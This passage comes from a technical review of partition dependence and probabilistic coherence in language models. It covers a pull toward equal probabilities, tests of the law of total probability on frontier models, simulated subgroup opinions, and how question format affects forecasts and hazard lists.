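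If Jev's estimates do lean toward 1/2, its training may be the cause. Almeida (2026), in *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, calls the method Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions. If the answer to about half of the yes/no questions in training was "yes", a model that was unsure of an answer would have been well calibrated if it stayed near 1/2. It might then keep doing so on questions where "yes" is right only a third of the time. This is speculation, because TypeSafe has not published the training details.

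Qwen's first-token probabilities lean toward "no" instead. A pull toward 1/2 can't lower an average that starts at 1/3, and it would need weights of 1.01 and 1.39 to explain the shortfalls for "not A" and "B or C", when the maximum is 1. It is more accurate to say that "yes" gets only part of the probability it should, about 71 percent for "A", 75 percent for "not A" and 65 percent for "B or C". The questions about complements lose the most points mainly because they start from a higher probability. These figures are averages, and the lean varies by label. The sum for "entailment" and its negation differed from 1 by 0.477 on average, and the sum for "contradiction" and its negation by only 0.105.

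The same model did not lean toward "no" when it wrote its probabilities out. Its written answers for single labels were nearly right on average, so the three would sum to about 1.03, and its answers for negations were slightly too high. The 0.71 from its first-token readout therefore reflects the readout method and does not show that Qwen underestimates each outcome. Low probabilities for the words "yes" and "no" explain only a little of the readout's error. On the questions about "B or C", keeping only the readings where the two words had a combined probability of at least 0.8 reduced the average error from 0.343 to 0.278.

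### Naming the parts of the complement

Support theory predicts that "either B or C" will get at least as much probability as "not A", because the first wording names each remaining outcome. Both systems gave "either B or C" less probability, by 0.050 for Jev and 0.063 for Qwen's first-token readout, so neither shows an unpacking effect. For Jev, the difference was 0.072 on ChaosNLI but only 0.014 on PubMedQA.

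The test was unlikely to show much of an unpacking effect, because the opening paragraph named and defined all three labels before every question. The phrase "either B or C" therefore added no new possibilities and could only make B and C more salient. A fairer test would not mention B or C anywhere in the shorter version.

Jev fits support theory better on separate judgments. Its answers summed to 1.05 for a label and its negation and to 1.14 for three labels, roughly as the theory predicts. Qwen's first-token readout does not fit the theory because both of its sums are well below 1.

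Some answers also broke the weaker rule that a label can't be more probable than an event that includes it. The checks compared a label, such as B, with "not A" or "B or C". Jev rated the label more than 0.05 above the event in 8.4 percent of checks, and Qwen's first-token readout did so in 14.5 percent.

### From GPT-3.5 to GPT-5

Earlier language models seemed to err much as people do. Zhu and Griffiths tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of LLaMA-2 on 24 pairs of events, half about the weather in England and half about politics. The models wrote a probability for each event and for combinations such as "A and B" and "A or B", and the researchers combined these into sums that should equal zero. One of them is

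P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B)

where A and "B and not A" are the two exclusive parts of "A or B". Under the Bayesian sampler, this sum averages d, because it has one more plus sign than minus signs. Sums with equal numbers of plus and minus signs should stay near zero, and sums with two more pluses than minuses should reach 2d. People's answers follow this pattern, and so did those of all four models. Larger models came closer to zero.

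Zhu and Griffiths concluded that the pattern is probably inherent in models trained to predict the next word. Results from newer models count against this. Qwen3.8-27B is trained to predict the next word, but its first-token probabilities err in the opposite direction. The reasoning model GPT-5 showed almost no error on some of these rules.

In *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, Freedman and Toni (2025) collected 517 uncertain claims, such as one about the average IQ of left-handed people, and wrote a negation for each with help from GPT-4o. They tested six models on 400 of the claims, but tested GPT-4o on only 100 because it cost more to run. They asked each model for its confidence in each claim five times and averaged the answers. The sum of GPT-4o's averages for a claim and its negation differed from 100 percent by more than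 5 points in 82 percent of pairs, and by more than 15 points in 46 percent. For Llama 3, a smaller model, the shares were 96.5 and 90.5 percent. Asking the models to think step by step made little difference.

These figures do not show whether the models leaned toward "yes" or "no", because they give only the size of each error. The prompt may have added to the errors by suggesting "moderate probabilities" in cases of doubt. This would cause an error if a model gave 70 percent to both a claim and its negation, but not if it gave 50 percent to each.

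*Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) found that GPT-5's probabilities for two opposing outcomes added up to one far more closely than people's did. In an earlier study, people had judged the chances that Joe Biden and Donald Trump would win various states in the 2020 US presidential election. Imannezhad and colleagues gave GPT-5 the same 78 questions in 553 sessions, each with the age, gender, education and home state of one participant. The sum of the probabilities that Trump and Biden would win the same state differed from one by an average of 0.248 for people and 0.00004 for GPT-5. Because GPT-5 answered in whole percentages, at most a handful of its 1,659 pairs can have added up to anything other than 100%.

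The study also includes a partition of four outcomes. For any two states, Trump can win both, Biden can win both, or each can win one, which can happen in two ways. The sum of GPT-5's four probabilities differed from 1 by about 0.001. For people, the difference was 1.25, which is worse than answering 1/2 every time, since those answers would sum to 2 and differ from 1 by only 1.

But Imannezhad and colleagues let GPT-5 see its seven most recent questions and answers, to imitate human memory. The six questions about single states came first in every session, so when GPT-5 reached the second candidate in a state, it could see its answer for the first and subtract it from 100. It is less clear how often it could see all its earlier answers about the four combinations. The researchers expected the memory window to have only a minor effect, but they did not try other lengths.

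Even with this help, GPT-5 was not fully coherent. It gave "A or B" a lower probability than one of its parts in 18.7 percent of cases, compared with 57.5 percent for people, and it gave "A and B" a higher probability than one of its parts in 18.8 percent. Knowledge of the election result does not seem to explain its good performance. When asked about the 2028 election with unnamed candidates, it made fewer of these errors and satisfied complementarity about as well.

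The GPT-5 and Qwen3.8-27B results cannot be compared directly because the tests differed in too many ways. GPT-5 reasoned before answering, wrote its probabilities out and could see its earlier answers, while Qwen answered each question alone with reasoning off. The GPT-5 result shows that a model can keep its answers consistent when it can see the earlier ones, but not that two users who ask about Trump and Biden in separate conversations would get probabilities that sum to one.

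### A direct test on language models

No published study appears to have repeated the experiments of Fox and Rottenstreich or of Fox and Clemen on a language model. The nearest evidence is Jev's average probability for a single label, which was 0.380 in a yes/no question and 1/3 in a list. That comparison changes both the type of question and the number of outcomes, and both versions begin by naming all three labels. In the human experiments, everyone gave a probability for the same event and only the wording changed.

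A direct test would ask a model both wordings of the Sunday question in separate conversations, so that it could not look back at one answer to make the other agree, as GPT-5 could. Both wordings are yes/no questions about the same event, so language models and Jev could all answer them.

The number of outcomes would have to vary. If an event covers k of n outcomes, its equal share is 1/2 under the two-outcome wording and k/n under the other, so the linear pull predicts a shift of

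w(1/2 − k/n)

With a w of 0.28, the two-outcome wording would raise the estimate by 0.10 for Sunday and by 0.13 for one stock among 30. It would lower the estimate by 0.06 for the event that the hottest day is a weekday. Plotting the observed shifts against (1/2 − k/n) for many events should give a straight line with slope w. If the two-outcome wording makes any event sound more likely, the line moves up without changing slope. The plot would therefore separate the two effects that are combined in Li and colleagues' averages.

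The test would need several paraphrases of each kind of wording, and the difference between the two kinds would have to exceed the differences among paraphrases of the same kind. Asking every version repeatedly would show how much the answers vary when the wording stays the same. Written probabilities may cluster on a few values, as Qwen's did, so the test would need many events to detect a small shift.

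The experimenter should also ask for the probability itself rather than infer it from the outcome a model names. In *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models*, Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues (2024) had models complete sentences, such as one about the sum of two dice, and measured the probability of each possible next word. These probabilities often differed greatly from the true ones, even though the models did well on multiple-choice questions about probability.

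The events should be new, because the original experiments may be in the models' training data. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026), which tests Jev for human biases, goes beyond the familiar versions of its tests for a similar reason. For the Fox and Clemen design, the experimenter could divide a quantity such as next month's rainfall into ranges at random and say so in the prompt, so that the ranges give no hint about the likely amount. Some prompts could also include relevant evidence, such as a forecast, to test whether w shrinks as it does when people know more. The experiment would cost little, at least with Jev, since Li and colleagues paid less than eight cents for 3,360 requests.

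## Building an estimate from cases or subgroups

We can also estimate Sunday's chances by considering what would make it hot and combining the answers. Suppose a warm front may arrive on Sunday. A judge gives the front a probability of 0.3, and gives Sunday a probability of 0.6 of being the hottest day if the front arrives and 0.1 if it does not. Together these numbers give Sunday an overall probability of

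0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.25

This is an example of the law of total probability, which holds for any partition into cases z:

P(X) = Σ P(z) × P(X given z)

The law follows from additivity. Sunday can be the hottest day with the front or without it, but not both, so the probabilities of those two outcomes must add up to the probability that Sunday is the hottest day. Each outcome's probability is the probability of its case times the probability that Sunday is hottest in that case. A coherent judge who gives the three numbers above must therefore also answer 0.25 when asked about Sunday directly. Cases based on wind direction would need different numbers but must give the same total. If the direct answer differs from the one calculated from cases, the judge's answers are partition dependent.

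### A test on seven frontier models

In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) ran this check on seven frontier models. The organization LawZero is developing a predictor whose training penalizes such gaps, and Potash wanted to know whether models without that training are already consistent.

Each item gives the model some records from which it must infer a hidden fact. In one item, three sources have reported on whether a textile plant will close by the end of the year. The prompt says that careful sources are right 85 percent of the time and careless ones 55 percent, that 65 percent of sources are careful, and that 30 percent of such claims are true. It also gives the sources' track records. The hidden fact is whether one source, the Vigoum Gazette, is careful. The correct probability that it is careful is 0.258. The plant's probability of closing is 0.114 if the Gazette is careful and 0.374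 if it is careless, so the overall probability is

0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

Potash asked for each of these probabilities in a separate call, so no model could see its other answers. In other items, the model had to infer which of three faults a machine had, or judge a claim made up of several sub-claims. These claims came from HoVer, a fact-checking data set, with the real names replaced by invented ones so that models could not answer from memory. Most types of item had a numerical version, which stated every rate, and a verbal version, which used words such as "usually". Every item had an exact correct answer, so Potash could measure coherence and accuracy separately.

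Potash measured the gap between the direct and rebuilt answers in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. A gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points near 50 percent, and fewer points closer to 0 or 100 percent.

### Separating rewording noise from persistent gaps

A gap can arise because the model's answers shift with the wording, or because its judgments disagree however the questions are worded. To separate the two, Potash asked some of the questions in three wordings, such as "What is the probability that" and "How likely is it that". Gaps of 0.3, 0 and −0.3 for one item average zero and look like noise, while a gap of 0.3 in all three wordings is a persistent disagreement.

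Averaging three wordings reduces noise but does not remove it. If σ² is the average variance of the gaps within an item, noise adds σ²/3 to the expected square of a three-wording average. Potash therefore subtracts that amount:

(persistent gap)² = average of (mean gap for each item)² − σ²/3

Potash then divides the squared persistent gap into the square of a lean shared by all items and the variation from item to item. A fixed correction could remove the shared lean but not the variation.

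The table gives the results in log-odds. A positive lean means direct answers tend to be higher than rebuilt ones. The average gap comes from 90 items in one wording. The persistent gap comes from a smaller set and gives extra weight to large gaps, so it is best to compare models within a column.

| Model | Average gap | Rewording noise | Persistent gap (95% interval) | Shared lean | Reasoning tokens per answer |
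|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) | −0.01 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.14) | +0.01 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.40) | +0.08 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 (0.00 to 0.32) | +0.05 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 (0.10 to 0.40) | −0.11 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.25) | −0.07 | 6,700 |
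| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 (0.15 to 0.48) | +0.14 | 1,100 |

GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed from its rebuilt ones by 1.5 percentage points on average, and Claude Opus 5.5's by 1.9. The difference between the two models was not significant, but both were significantly more coherent than Gemini, GLM and Haiku.

Gemini and GLM have the same average gap, but GLM's gaps mostly scatter around zero as the wording changes, so averaging several answers would shrink them. Gemini's gaps vary just as much, but around values other than zero, so averaging would not remove them. DeepSeek was almost exactly coherent on most items and far off on a few. The intervals are wide because the noise estimates come from only 57 items.

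### Where the gaps arise

The gaps nearly disappear when a simple calculation gives the answer. On the numerical items about sources and faults, no model's average gap exceeded 0.055. Six of the seven models also stayed between 0.04 and 0.11 on the verbal fault items, so turning words into numbers was not the main difficulty. The largest gaps were on verbal items with compound claims, where Gemini averaged 0.64 and Haiku 0.80.

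A compound claim is true only if all its sub-claims are true. On the numerical versions of these items, Haiku's direct answers averaged 0.22 higher than its rebuilt ones, as we would expect if it overestimated compound claims relative to their parts. On the verbal versions, Gemini's direct answers were 0.32 lower than its rebuilt ones, so the models do not all make the same mistake.

A pull toward 1/2 could produce gaps that differ in sign from item to item. Potash does not test this, but the prediction is easy to derive. If there are two cases and every answer moves toward 1/2 with weight w, the direct answer minus the rebuilt one is

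w(1 − w)(s − m)

where s is the probability that the evidence supports and m is the plain average of the event's probabilities in the two cases. In the warm-front example, s is 0.25 and m is 0.35. With w = 0.3, the direct answer is 0.325 and the rebuilt one 0.346. This gap can never exceed 12.5 percentage points, because w(1 − w) is at most 1/4 and s and m differ by at most 1/2. Gemini's average of 0.64 on the hardest items would be about 16 points near 50 percent, so the pull alone probably cannot explain it. The weight would also have to be close to zero on the items that models can calculate.

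Potash also tested a causal version of the law, with one revealing failure. The item describes 300 batteries from two production lines and asks how likely a battery is to keep its capacity if someone charges it slowly, whichever line it came from. Older-line batteries made up 54 percent of the total. When charged slowly, 79.1 percent of them kept their capacity, compared with 38.6 percent of newer-line batteries. The correct answer is therefore

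0.54 × 0.791 + 0.46 × 0.386 = 0.605

DeepSeek gave all these component probabilities correctly in separate calls, but its direct answer was 0.6735, the success rate among the batteries that technicians had actually charged slowly, most of which came from the older line. GLM made the same mistake about fast charging. On the other causal items, every model's direct answer matched its rebuilt one almost exactly.

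Violations of the law also occur in models that do not work with language. *Do Tabular Foundation Models Agree with Themselves?* (2026) tests models that predict missing values in tables. The researchers compared a model's direct prediction of one missing value with an average of its predictions for each possible value of a second missing entry, weighted by the model's own probabilities for that entry. The two results differed systematically.

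### Reasoning length and accuracy

Longer reasoning was not associated with smaller gaps. The two most coherent models used the fewest tokens, while Grok, GLM and Gemini used 9 to 18 times as many and were less coherent. That comparison is weak because the models differ in many other ways and Potash could not give them all the same effort setting. Comparing the three wordings of the same question is a better test because it holds the difficulty fixed. In that test, the correlation between the amount of reasoning and the size of the gap was between −0.08 and +0.13 for each model, and never significantly different from zero. These results do not show what would happen without reasoning, since every model reasoned to some extent.

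Larger gaps went with larger errors. Within each model, the rank correlation between the gap and the error of the direct answer was between 0.40 and 0.62. Part of this correlation follows from arithmetic, because if two answers are 1.0 apart, at least one must be 0.5 or more from the truth. Even if the two errors were independent, normally distributed and equally large on average, the rank correlation would be about 0.37. Differences in difficulty between items could raise it further, so the observed correlations are weak evidence about how incoherence arises.

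The gap can still help flag answers that may be inaccurate, because it can be computed without knowing the correct answer. The average error of direct answers was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large when the gap was above 0.5 as when it was at most 0.1. *Operadic consistency* (2026) reports a similar signal for questions with definite answers. Across seventeen models and five benchmarks, agreement between a direct answer and one built from sub-questions was a strong sign that the answer was correct.

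A large gap does not show which of the two answers is wrong, so the next table compares their average errors in log-odds. The last column covers only the cases with a gap above 0.5, with the number of cases in brackets.

| Model | Error of direct answer | Error of rebuilt answer | Rebuilt answer closer, all cases | Rebuilt answer closer, large gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.34 | 0.33 | 47% | 100% (2) |
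| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 43% | 25% (4) |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.37 | 0.44 | 40% | 38% (16) |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 47% | 50% (20) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.73 | 0.66 | 49% | 64% (25) |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 39% | 50% (26) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 44% | 28% (32) |

Rebuilding the answer helped Gemini a little and hurt Haiku and DeepSeek. No model's rebuilt answers were closer to the truth in more than half of all cases.

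### Populations divided into subgroups

The same law applies to opinions. The share of a population that agrees with a statement is the average of the shares in its subgroups, weighted by their sizes. In *Partition, Prompt, Aggregate*, Wolf, Kleine Buening and colleagues (2026) divide a population in two and keep dividing the parts until the subgroups are narrow. They describe each subgroup to a model, ask for an estimate, and combine the answers into an estimate for the whole population.

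Frontier models widely violated the law in several subject areas. When models answered as members of described groups, estimates rebuilt from finer subgroups were often closer to human data than direct estimates were. Wolf and colleagues call this the macro fallacy, and found it across different estimation tasks and ways of dividing the population. They conclude that models have relevant information about subgroups but do not reliably use it when estimating the total.

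That conclusion can hold even when some subgroup answers are wrong, because errors can cancel. Suppose 60 percent of one group and 40 percent of an equally large one support a policy, but a model answers 80 and 20 percent. The rebuilt total is correct, at 50 percent, but each group's answer is off by 20 points. Answering 50 percent for both groups would have been off by only 10 points for each.

Real models seem to make errors of this size. Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, compared three leading models with ten surveys from the United States and Canada. The models' answers for particular groups were less accurate than giving every group the survey's average answer. The models exaggerated or compressed differences between groups, depending on the topic. *Necessary for What?* (2026) found that models flattened or reversed differences in attitudes between groups, most sharply for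 religion and ethnic origin. In *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026), adding personal details to the prompt did not consistently improve answers for subgroups, and it could shift errors from some groups to others.

A simpler check requires no survey data or subgroup sizes. A population's average is a weighted average of its subgroups' averages, so it must lie between the lowest and highest of them. Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2026), in *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, asked models how harmful men, women and the average person would consider various claims, on a six-point scale. Of the 96 combinations of model, topic and prompt they report, only 12 gave results compatible with the average falling between men's and women's opinions on at least 80 percent of claims. Only 2 gave results compatible with a threshold of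 90 percent.

Neumann and colleagues also tested whether one fixed mixture of men and women could explain all the average opinions on a topic. It could in 19 of the 96 combinations. GPT-5-mini, the only reasoning model, did not do markedly better than the others. The first test is very hard to pass when the two groups' answers are close, because a small error can push the average outside the range between them. On abortion, for example, GPT-5-mini's average difference between women and men was only 0.10 points. The paper's statistical test allows for variation between repeated answers, but not for a small bias caused by the wording of the question about the average person.

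### When the rebuilt estimate is worse

Older models gave the opposite result from the macro fallacy on at least one question. Li, Li and Qiu (2025), in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, had GPT-4 and three Llama 3.1 models answer questions from a 2020 American election survey as people of a given sex, race, education and religion. They then combined the answers using the survey's weights. On abortion, GPT-4 and the largest Llama model mostly chose "always permit" when the descriptions were less detailed. When religion was added as the fourth characteristic, they mostly chose to permit abortion only in cases of rape, incest or danger to the woman's life. About half of the survey's respondents had chosen "always permit", and 23 percent had chosen the more restrictive answer.

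For women, GPT-4's accuracy fell from about 0.5 when given only the person's sex to about 0.35 when Li, Li and Qiu rebuilt the answer from all four characteristics. These scores are poor evidence on their own because they measure how often an answer drawn from the model would match one drawn from the survey, so a model scores higher by always giving the most common answer. On abortion, a model that reproduced every subgroup's answers exactly would score 0.44 overall, less than GPT-4's 0.49. The change in the leading answer is better evidence that the rebuilt estimate was worse.

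On immigration, the direct and rebuilt answers agreed more closely, probably because the three larger models gave one answer a probability above 0.95 in nearly every subgroup. Subgroup estimates that ignore the differences between groups are more easily consistent with the direct answer. In the survey, one answer had a share above 95 percent in only about 30 percent of subgroups.

The error in a rebuilt estimate has two sources. With two cases, let q be the true probability of the first case, and let e₁ and e₂ be the errors in the event's probability in each case. If the judge's probability for the first case is too high by h, and the judge's probabilities for the event in the two cases differ by g, the total error is

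hg + qe₁ + (1 − q)e₂

The first term is the error from weighting the cases wrongly, and it matters more when the cases differ greatly. The other two terms can cancel if they have opposite signs, but not if every case has the same error.

In Potash's test, the model had to estimate the weights as well as the conditional probabilities. When DeepSeek's gaps were large, its biggest errors were in the weights, so rebuilding the estimate added an error that its direct answers could avoid. In the election survey, the weights came from real respondents, so the loss of accuracy must have come from the subgroup answers. Mentioning religion seems to have shifted many of those answers in the same direction, and averaging cannot remove a shared error. The same trade-off appeared in the tests on label categories, where deciding in stages made Jev less accurate and Laya more accurate.

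An estimate built from simulated people also depends on whether the model gives a probability or a single choice for each person. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (Özkan, 2026) compared asking a model once for the distribution of answers in Turkey with having it act as individual survey respondents and pooling their choices. In a past national election, the largest party won 42.6 percent of the vote, but the pooled choices gave it 88.0 percent. Single choices can cause such an error even if the model's probabilities are coherent, because the law of total probability requires each person's probability of voting for the party. If every person has a 55 percent chance of voting for a party and the model always names the likelier choice, the party's pooled share will be 100 percent instead of 55 percent.

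The direct estimate of the same election was much better, with a total variation distance of 0.051 from the official result, compared with 0.454 for the pooled choices. Özkan attributes this to memory, because the election took place before the model's training data ended and its result was well known. A direct answer may have this advantage whenever a published total exists, but Potash removed it by using invented names. Comparing the two methods on an election held after training would show whether the direct estimate is still better without memory of the result.

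## Effects on forecasts, risk assessments and stated uncertainty

Anyone who asks a model for a probability must choose which outcomes to offer, and that choice sets the partition. Researchers have measured some of the effects in models. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, gave less coherent stock forecasts when it answered one question at a time, and merging options in questions about images often changed the decision a program would make. For forecasts made from ranges and for hazard lists, the main evidence comes from people, and the effects on a model's answers are predictions based on the linear pull toward equal probabilities for all outcomes.

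### Question formats and range boundaries

A forecasting question usually takes one of three forms. "Will inflation be above 3 percent next year?" is a yes/no question. In a multiple-choice question, the questioner sets several exclusive outcomes, such as "below 2 percent", "2 to 3 percent" and "above 3 percent", and the forecaster gives each a probability. A numerical question asks for a whole distribution, often as quantiles, which are values that the result has a given chance of falling below. For quantiles, the questioner sets the probabilities and the forecaster supplies the values. A forecaster whose 90th percentile is 4 percent, for instance, gives inflation a probability of 0.9 of staying below 4 percent.

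Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 0.30 that inflation will be above 3 percent, and the judge gives the equal share a weight w of 0.3. The table shows the estimates that the linear pull produces for four ways of dividing the possibilities.

| Outcomes offered | Equal share for "above 3 percent" | Judged probability |
|---|---|---|
| Above 3; not above 3 | 1/2 | 36% |
| Below 2; 2 to 3; above 3 | 1/3 | 31% |
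| Below 1; 1 to 2; 2 to 3; above 3 | 1/4 | 28.5% |
| Below 3; 3 to 4; 4 to 5; above 5 | 3/4 | 43.5% |

The last two lists both have four ranges, so the 15-point difference between them comes only from where the boundaries lie. The effect on rare outcomes is proportionally larger. If the evidence supports only 0.02 for inflation above 5 percent, the last list gives that range

0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3/4 = 0.089

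A distribution built from these answers would give high inflation more than four times the probability it should have. Human traders' prices leaned toward equal probabilities for the ranges on offer, but the same tendency in a language model's forecasts is still a prediction.

Real tournaments do divide quantities this way. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, tested twelve models on questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus. Eleven of them did worse on economics than on politics. Lu suggests this may be because economic questions often split one quantity into separate yes/no questions, such as whether inflation will be below 2 percent, between 2 and 3, or above 3. Lu did not test this explanation, and also suggests that the models may just be worse with numbers.

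A pull toward 1/2 is probably too weak to explain the gap between the economics and politics scores. Lu used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the result (1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not). The pull moves a yes/no answer by w(1/2 − s), where s is the evidence-based probability. If s is correct, this raises the expected score by the square of that amount, which is at most 0.0225 when w = 0.3. GPT-4.1 scored 0.174 on economics and 0.128 on politics, a difference of 0.046, and the pull would also have affected its yes/no answers about politics.

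### The same event in two formats

Andrews and Sarkar divided a stock's next daily return into four ranges, with boundaries at −1, 0 and 1 standard deviations. These ranges combine into 14 events, excluding the impossible event and the certain one. For each of 100 combinations of stock and day, they asked GPT-OSS-120B about each event in a separate session, and then about all 14 in one request.

The separate answers were slightly incoherent. The largest change needed to make them coherent averaged 0.21 percentage points. It was at least half a point for 15 of the 100 combinations and at least one point for 6. When the model answered all 14 questions together, the incoherence fell to about the level that rounding would produce. Random variation does not explain the difference, since 95 percent of the separate answers were identical in all five repeats. Pairing an event with its complement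 in one request also reduced the incoherence, but pairing less closely related events increased it.

This experiment measures the effect of asking about events separately or together. Because every prompt listed the same four ranges, it does not measure the effect of moving the boundaries between them.

The other fourteen models, which answered only the separate questions, were all less coherent than GPT-OSS-120B. Mistral Small 3.2 was the least coherent, and its answers needed adjustments of up to 19.9 points on average. The models differed much less in accuracy, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216, although the more coherent models tended to be more accurate. A user who chose a model by its Brier score alone could easily miss a hundredfold difference in coherence.

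Andrews and Sarkar also found that adding the company's name and a news headline made the answers significantly less coherent. Forecasting programs usually supply news to the model, so they may have the same problem, though that is an inference from one model and one kind of question. Answers were also less coherent for questions about a single trading day two, five or ten years ahead, with average adjustments of 0.70 to 0.80 points. Forecasts that far ahead can't be scored for years. The long-range questions were also worded differently, so the distance in time may not be the only cause.

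Formats can also differ in how they ask the model to answer while offering the same outcomes. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) compares asking for a single number with asking for five estimates and a weight for each, which the researchers then average. It finds that the longer format does not uniformly reduce bias. Any difference between the results of these two formats would be an effect of elicitation, not partition dependence.

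### Where model forecasters now stand

The best forecasting systems are now about as accurate as skilled people. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots, which are programs built on language models. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, where zero means that the teams did equally well, but the difference was far from significant (p = 0.935). The bots had trailed by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. When people and bots competed individually, professionals took the top four places. On another benchmark, AI models have likely matched superforecasters, who are people with exceptional forecasting records (Forecasting Research Institute, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*).

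In Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament, the bot team's performance against the professionals varied by question type, but the results don't isolate the effect of format. The bots trailed by 2.51 points on 63 yes/no questions and by 5.02 on 9 multiple-choice questions, and led by 3.47 on 21 numerical questions. Metaculus itself warns against giving these figures much weight. Each format also covered different events, so the bots may have known more about the events in the numerical questions. To isolate the effect of format, a tournament would have to ask the same bots about the same event in more than one format.

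Metaculus's aggregation method would also hide some errors. For a multiple-choice question, it takes the median probability for each option and rescales the medians to sum to one, whatever their total was.

The prompt for Metaculus's own bots might affect partition dependence in two ways, though both are conjectures. On yes/no questions, Metaculus asks for one scenario that leads to "no" and one that leads to "yes", which may encourage the model to consider only two outcomes even when "no" covers many. It also advises giving extra weight to the status quo, which would counteract a pull toward 1/2 when the event is an unlikely change.

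### What a single threshold misses

A model can score well on yes/no questions and still forecast distributions poorly. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, asked up to 29 models for five quantiles of quantities whose growth accelerates and may then suddenly stop, such as cases in an epidemic. The more capable models made worse forecasts at long horizons.

Whether this failure affects a forecast's score depends on the scoring rule. Suppose an epidemic has reached 1,000 cases a week, and two forecasters both give a probability of 0.7 that weekly cases will exceed 1,000 in four months. The first forecaster's 90th percentile is 5,000 cases and the second's is 500,000. A Brier score for the yes/no question "more than 1,000?" will be the same for both, whatever happens. If cases fall to 800, however, the second forecast was much worse. The continuous ranked probability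 score (CRPS) adds up the Brier score over every possible threshold, so it penalizes probability placed far above the result.

In simulated epidemics, more capable models tended to forecast less accurately: the rank correlation between general capability and accuracy, measured by the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), was −0.62. The correlation was +0.61 in a control with steady growth and the same kind of sudden drop, so the drops alone do not cause this. On 1,339 historical records of measles seasons in American states, the correlation fell from +0.64 for forecasts two weeks ahead to −0.42 at sixteen weeks. The more capable models raised their upper quantiles to follow the growth but hardly moved their lower quantiles.

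Knowing that growth might stop did not always improve forecasts. When forecasting prices during Brazil's hyperinflation of the 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform could stabilize prices, but it still followed the trend and gave medians about seven million times too high.

Merrill and colleagues also used a strategy game in which computer-run civilizations compete. They asked models whether a civilization's treasury would exceed its earlier level, for example, and separately asked for the treasury's future value. More capable models did better on the yes/no questions and worse on the numerical ones at long horizons. To test whether the format caused the reversal, the researchers derived yes/no probabilities from the quantiles the models had already given. On the quantities that often declined in the game, the correlation with capability was +0.50 for the derived Brier scores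 and −0.51 for CRPS.

The reversal appears within a single set of forecasts, so it comes from the scoring rule. It is not evidence of partition dependence, because regrouping the outcomes did not change any event's probability. The reversal does matter when choosing a question, because someone who needs to know how many hospital beds an epidemic could require cannot learn that from a question about one threshold, even if the answer is accurate.

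### Splitting the catch-all in a hazard list

Risk assessments often end with a category such as "all other causes", and the assessor decides how many causes it covers. Suppose a hospital lists four possible main causes of its next power failure: a grid failure, a generator fault, a switching error and all other causes. A second list replaces "all other causes" with fuel shortage, flooding, fire and cyberattack, which we assume cover the same possibilities. The table shows the probabilities, in percent, that a judge with w = 0.3 is predicted to give.

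| Cause | Supported by the evidence | List of four | List of seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid failure | 50 | 42.5 | 39.3 |
| Generator fault | 25 | 25.0 | 21.8 |
| Switching error | 15 | 18.0 | 14.8 |
| All other causes | 10 | 14.5 | 24.1 (total of four) |

Splitting the catch-all raises its total probability by 9.6 points and changes the order of priorities. A generator fault has a much higher estimated probability than the whole catch-all in the short list, but a lower one than the same group of causes in the long list.

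If a catch-all in a list of n is split into m named causes, the rise is

w(m/(n + m − 1) − 1/n)

The formula has no term for evidence, so the total for this list rises by about 0.32w whether the evidence supports 10 percent or 1 percent for the other causes. A more cautious assessor might name the four causes and also keep a smaller catch-all. Five of the eight entries would then cover other causes, and the total would rise by 0.375w, or 11.3 points.

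The direction matches the fault-tree experiment, in which people gave too few cases to "all other problems" when it covered several missing branches. The size of the effect for a given model is much less certain. When researchers gave the decision model Jev a paraphrase of a wrong answer as an extra option, its answers corresponded to a w of only about 0.1, which would mean a 3-point rise here. Vision models lost far more than that when options were merged, but their merged options named every member, unlike "all other causes", which names none.

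Many risk registers ask about each hazard separately instead of using one list. Every question then has two outcomes, and a pull toward 1/2 has its greatest effect on rare events. For example, if each of four rare causes has a 0.5 percent chance of being the one that closes a plant this year, their total probability is 2 percent. If the pull acts on odds with w = 0.3, the judge gives each cause 2.4 percent, for a total of 9.6 percent, but gives 6.2 percent when asked a single question about all four. If the pull acts on the probabilities themselves, the separate answers total 61 percent and the single answer is 16 percent. An assessor would probably notice that a total of 61 percent is too high, but 9.6 percent might look reasonable.

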